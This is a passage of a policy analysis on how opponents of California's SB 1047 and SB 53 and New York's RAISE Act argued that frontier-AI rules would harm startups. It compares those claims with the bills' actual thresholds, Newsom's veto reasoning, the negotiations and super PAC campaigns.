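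By late August, SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold for new models and a $10 million one for fine-tuning, and legislators had removed the perjury clause. The California Chamber of Commerce nonetheless said in capital letters in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was "not limited to large developers". It predicted harm to startups that wanted to build on the latest models, small businesses that used AI, and researchers and independent laboratories. The Chamber acknowledged the changes on perjury and timing but said most of the bill's problems remained.

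On a careful reading, the chamber's argument is about downstream effects. The thresholds did not change the original developer's responsibility for most modified copies. The chamber's example was a stranger who fine-tunes a model on biological or nuclear weapons data that the developer never had, and the Assembly's own committee had raised nearly the same difficulty. But a reader who saw only the words in capital letters would have thought that ordinary startups had to comply.

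Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also dismissed the August amendments, calling them "window dressing", SC Media reported. In a statement on the possible veto, the AI Alliance wrote that its concerns from May remained, including those about startups' access to advanced models. That position was consistent, since the amendments changed little about that access, but the statement did not mention that the bill had changed since May.

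The joint letter that NetChoice (2024) published is harder to defend. Its signatories complained of "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". No agency could change the dollar thresholds, so a startup that planned to spend $2 million on training had no such uncertainty.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added small businesses that use AI to the list of supposed victims. It told Newsom that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI, and that SB 1047 could deter them and startups from using open-source models. Most of those businesses aren't small developers. The bill would have affected a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails only if it made the chatbot worse or more expensive.

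The concessions moved Anthropic, a large developer, from asking for changes to cautious approval. Ng thought the amended bill was less bad but still opposed it, and no leading advocate for startups dropped its opposition.

### Newsom's veto and the smaller models

Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 was close to the opposite of the startup complaint. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and might give the public a false sense of security. He thought smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he didn't mention startups.

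A bill can leave out dangerous small models and still harm startups through the models they depend on, but the two complaints require different remedies. Legislators would have had to extend the rules to some cheaper models to satisfy Newsom, including some developed by startups or university groups. But they had to keep such models out to satisfy people who feared that startups would be covered.

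In its August alert, the California Chamber of Commerce made two complaints that no threshold based on size could have answered together. It warned of devastation among startups, and it said the bill's reliance on computing power and cost let developers of cheaper, more efficient models cause critical harms "unchecked".

Under a test of dangerous capabilities, a startup with a harmless model might, at least on paper, have passed and owed nothing more. But it would first have to run the test, which could cost more than comparing its computing bill with a statutory threshold. The February version of SB 1047 had moved partway toward such a test with its performance clause, which the Heritage Foundation called "vague and expansive". Legislators deleted the clause, which made the bill narrower, and Newsom then criticized the bill's narrowness when he vetoed it.

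### SB 53 and the complaint that it exempted too many

California's legislators tried again in 2025 with a clearer exemption for small developers. When the Assembly's privacy committee took up SB 53 in July, the bill had a compute threshold but no financial threshold. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, borrowing a figure Anthropic had mentioned in a proposal a week earlier.

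The Chamber of Progress told the committee that the safety plans would be a heavy administrative burden for "startups and smaller companies". It also complained that a $100 million threshold on the cost of computing might leave out smaller models that posed real risks, but SB 53 had no such threshold.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted Newsom's veto message and argued that the bill should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. The July text already addressed this objection in part. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources could cause a catastrophe, the office had to propose a remedy to the legislature, but it couldn't extend the law to those developers on its own.

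In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association responded with a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The groups thanked the bill's author for improving it but objected that it concentrated on large developers "to the exclusion of other developers" whose models might cause catastrophes. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what a small developer could do.

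Trade groups that spoke for the largest developers raised Newsom's complaint against SB 53's exemption, which was supposed to protect startups. The argument was respectable. Newsom's expert group had warned about company-size tests for the same reason, and the associations had said much the same about SB 1047. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the belief that frontier AI rules should above all spare small companies.

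Another of their requests would also have reduced the largest developers' obligations. They wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties end once an unrelated party has substantially modified its model. That would have eased the worry about publishing model weights, which matters to startups. It would also have left nobody responsible for many modified models, since the startups that modified them would rarely have passed the compute threshold themselves.

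The concessions in the September amendments mostly helped companies like Google and OpenAI. Of the 13 changes the committee lists, only two depend on a developer's revenue: the higher threshold, and the lighter report for developers below it. The others included dropping the outside audits planned for 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and letting developers report the risks of internal models to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

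The higher threshold barely weakened the bill at the time. It affected only companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned between $100 million and $500 million a year, and none were publicly known.

Andreessen Horowitz responded more mildly than it had in 2024. Its staff had recommended revenue thresholds that spring. When Newsom signed the bill, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, gave it some credit for considering startups. He still objected to regulating how developers build models, and he thought the greatest danger was that states rather than Congress would govern AI. According to the interview article with Wiener, the firm had also begun to suggest that some Californian bills might violate the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce, an objection that would apply even to a law covering only the largest companies.

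### The RAISE Act and its replacement

The American Innovators Network lobbied in Albany and ran a public campaign. On its page *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, it told visitors that the RAISE Act put hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk and that "every startup will eventually be covered". The network reasoned that the $100 million threshold counted a company's spending over its whole life, including all of its research.

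The Act did count lifetime spending, but only spending on computing for frontier models. The network also repeated the AI Alliance's mistake about distilled models that cost $5 million.

By December 2025, AI companies and startups were urging Governor Hochul to make the Act more like California's SB 53, Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. She sent back a draft that replaced the original text almost entirely with California's. Those who had objected to the spending threshold thus got the revenue threshold they preferred.

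They got much more than that. According to a person who described the negotiations to Axios, Hochul's draft removed a requirement for detailed standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. It also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A threshold would have been enough to protect startups from that ban, so deleting the ban mainly helped the largest developers. It may also have helped those who build on open weights, because without the ban, developers have one less reason to withhold a model.

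The legislature and Hochul then negotiated a final version with some stricter terms than California's, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when she signed it, while also asking for a federal law. On this bill, at least one large developer's opposition was reduced by a large concession, which changed both the duties and who had to perform them.

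### The campaign against Alex Bores

One part of the opposition, the super PAC Leading the Future, didn't ease. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. This one is backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The Tech Oversight Project put its spending against Bores in the millions.

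The committee's first advertisements in Bores's Manhattan district ran the same week that Hochul sent back her rewrite. They claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and "fail to keep people safe", Axios reported. The committee was attacking Bores over the bill while the governor was replacing its text with the version AI companies had asked for. Later advertisements criticised him over something unrelated to startups, his past work at Palantir, a data company that serves US immigration authorities.

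This behaviour is unsurprising for a committee that wants to discourage other legislators, because punishing a legislator for a bill may deter others even after the bill has changed. Andreessen Horowitz had already funded a similar effort. Karpf reported that by July 2024 it had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The Tech Oversight Project says that Leading the Future copies Fairshake's methods and shares one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto.

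In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and a committee linked to that group spent money to support Bores. That put executives of two large developers on opposite sides of one congressional primary, so it also wasn't a contest between small companies and large ones. The June primary couldn't settle whether the RAISE Act threatened startups, because voters were choosing among several candidates and most voters had never read the bill.

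On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. One reason given in the order was that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". That is a fair objection to laws like Colorado's, which the order criticised by name and which did apply to small companies, but it doesn't fit SB 53. Startups below that law's compute threshold have nothing to comply with, and this would still be true if other states copied it.

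### Other reasons for staying opposed

Most opponents had several objections, and exempting startups answered only one of them, so the exemption alone was not enough to make them supporters. When the California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto in September 2024, it objected to liability regardless of fault, shutdown requirements, and rules that would make cloud companies collect information on their customers. A year later, the associations that criticised SB 53 also wanted 60 days to correct violations and more protection for trade secrets. These other objections do not explain why some opponents still made startups their leading argument.

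Investors have the best explanation for opposing rules that exempt small developers. Andreessen Horowitz buys shares in small companies because it hopes they will become large, so an exemption that ends at $500 million in revenue protects them only until the investment succeeds. The firm can sincerely oppose a rule on behalf of a company that won't be covered for years. But this concern is about future large developers and doesn't apply to open-source volunteers or professors.

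The largest developers may also have been sincere. Meta wants startups to build on Llama because their improvements to it and their habit of using it strengthen Meta's position against closed models. Google and Microsoft sell computing to startups, so all three companies would lose something if startups did badly. That interest doesn't extend to startups that become competitors, which may be why Meta wrote about startups' access to models while associations that include Meta objected to exempting smaller developers.

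Timing explains some of the remaining opposition. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 were published only days before the committee's hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. Associations also need their members to agree before they can withdraw an objection. This could explain why the Chamber of Progress was still listed as opposed, but it doesn't explain the opposition of TechNet and its partners, who had read the new threshold and objected to it in writing.
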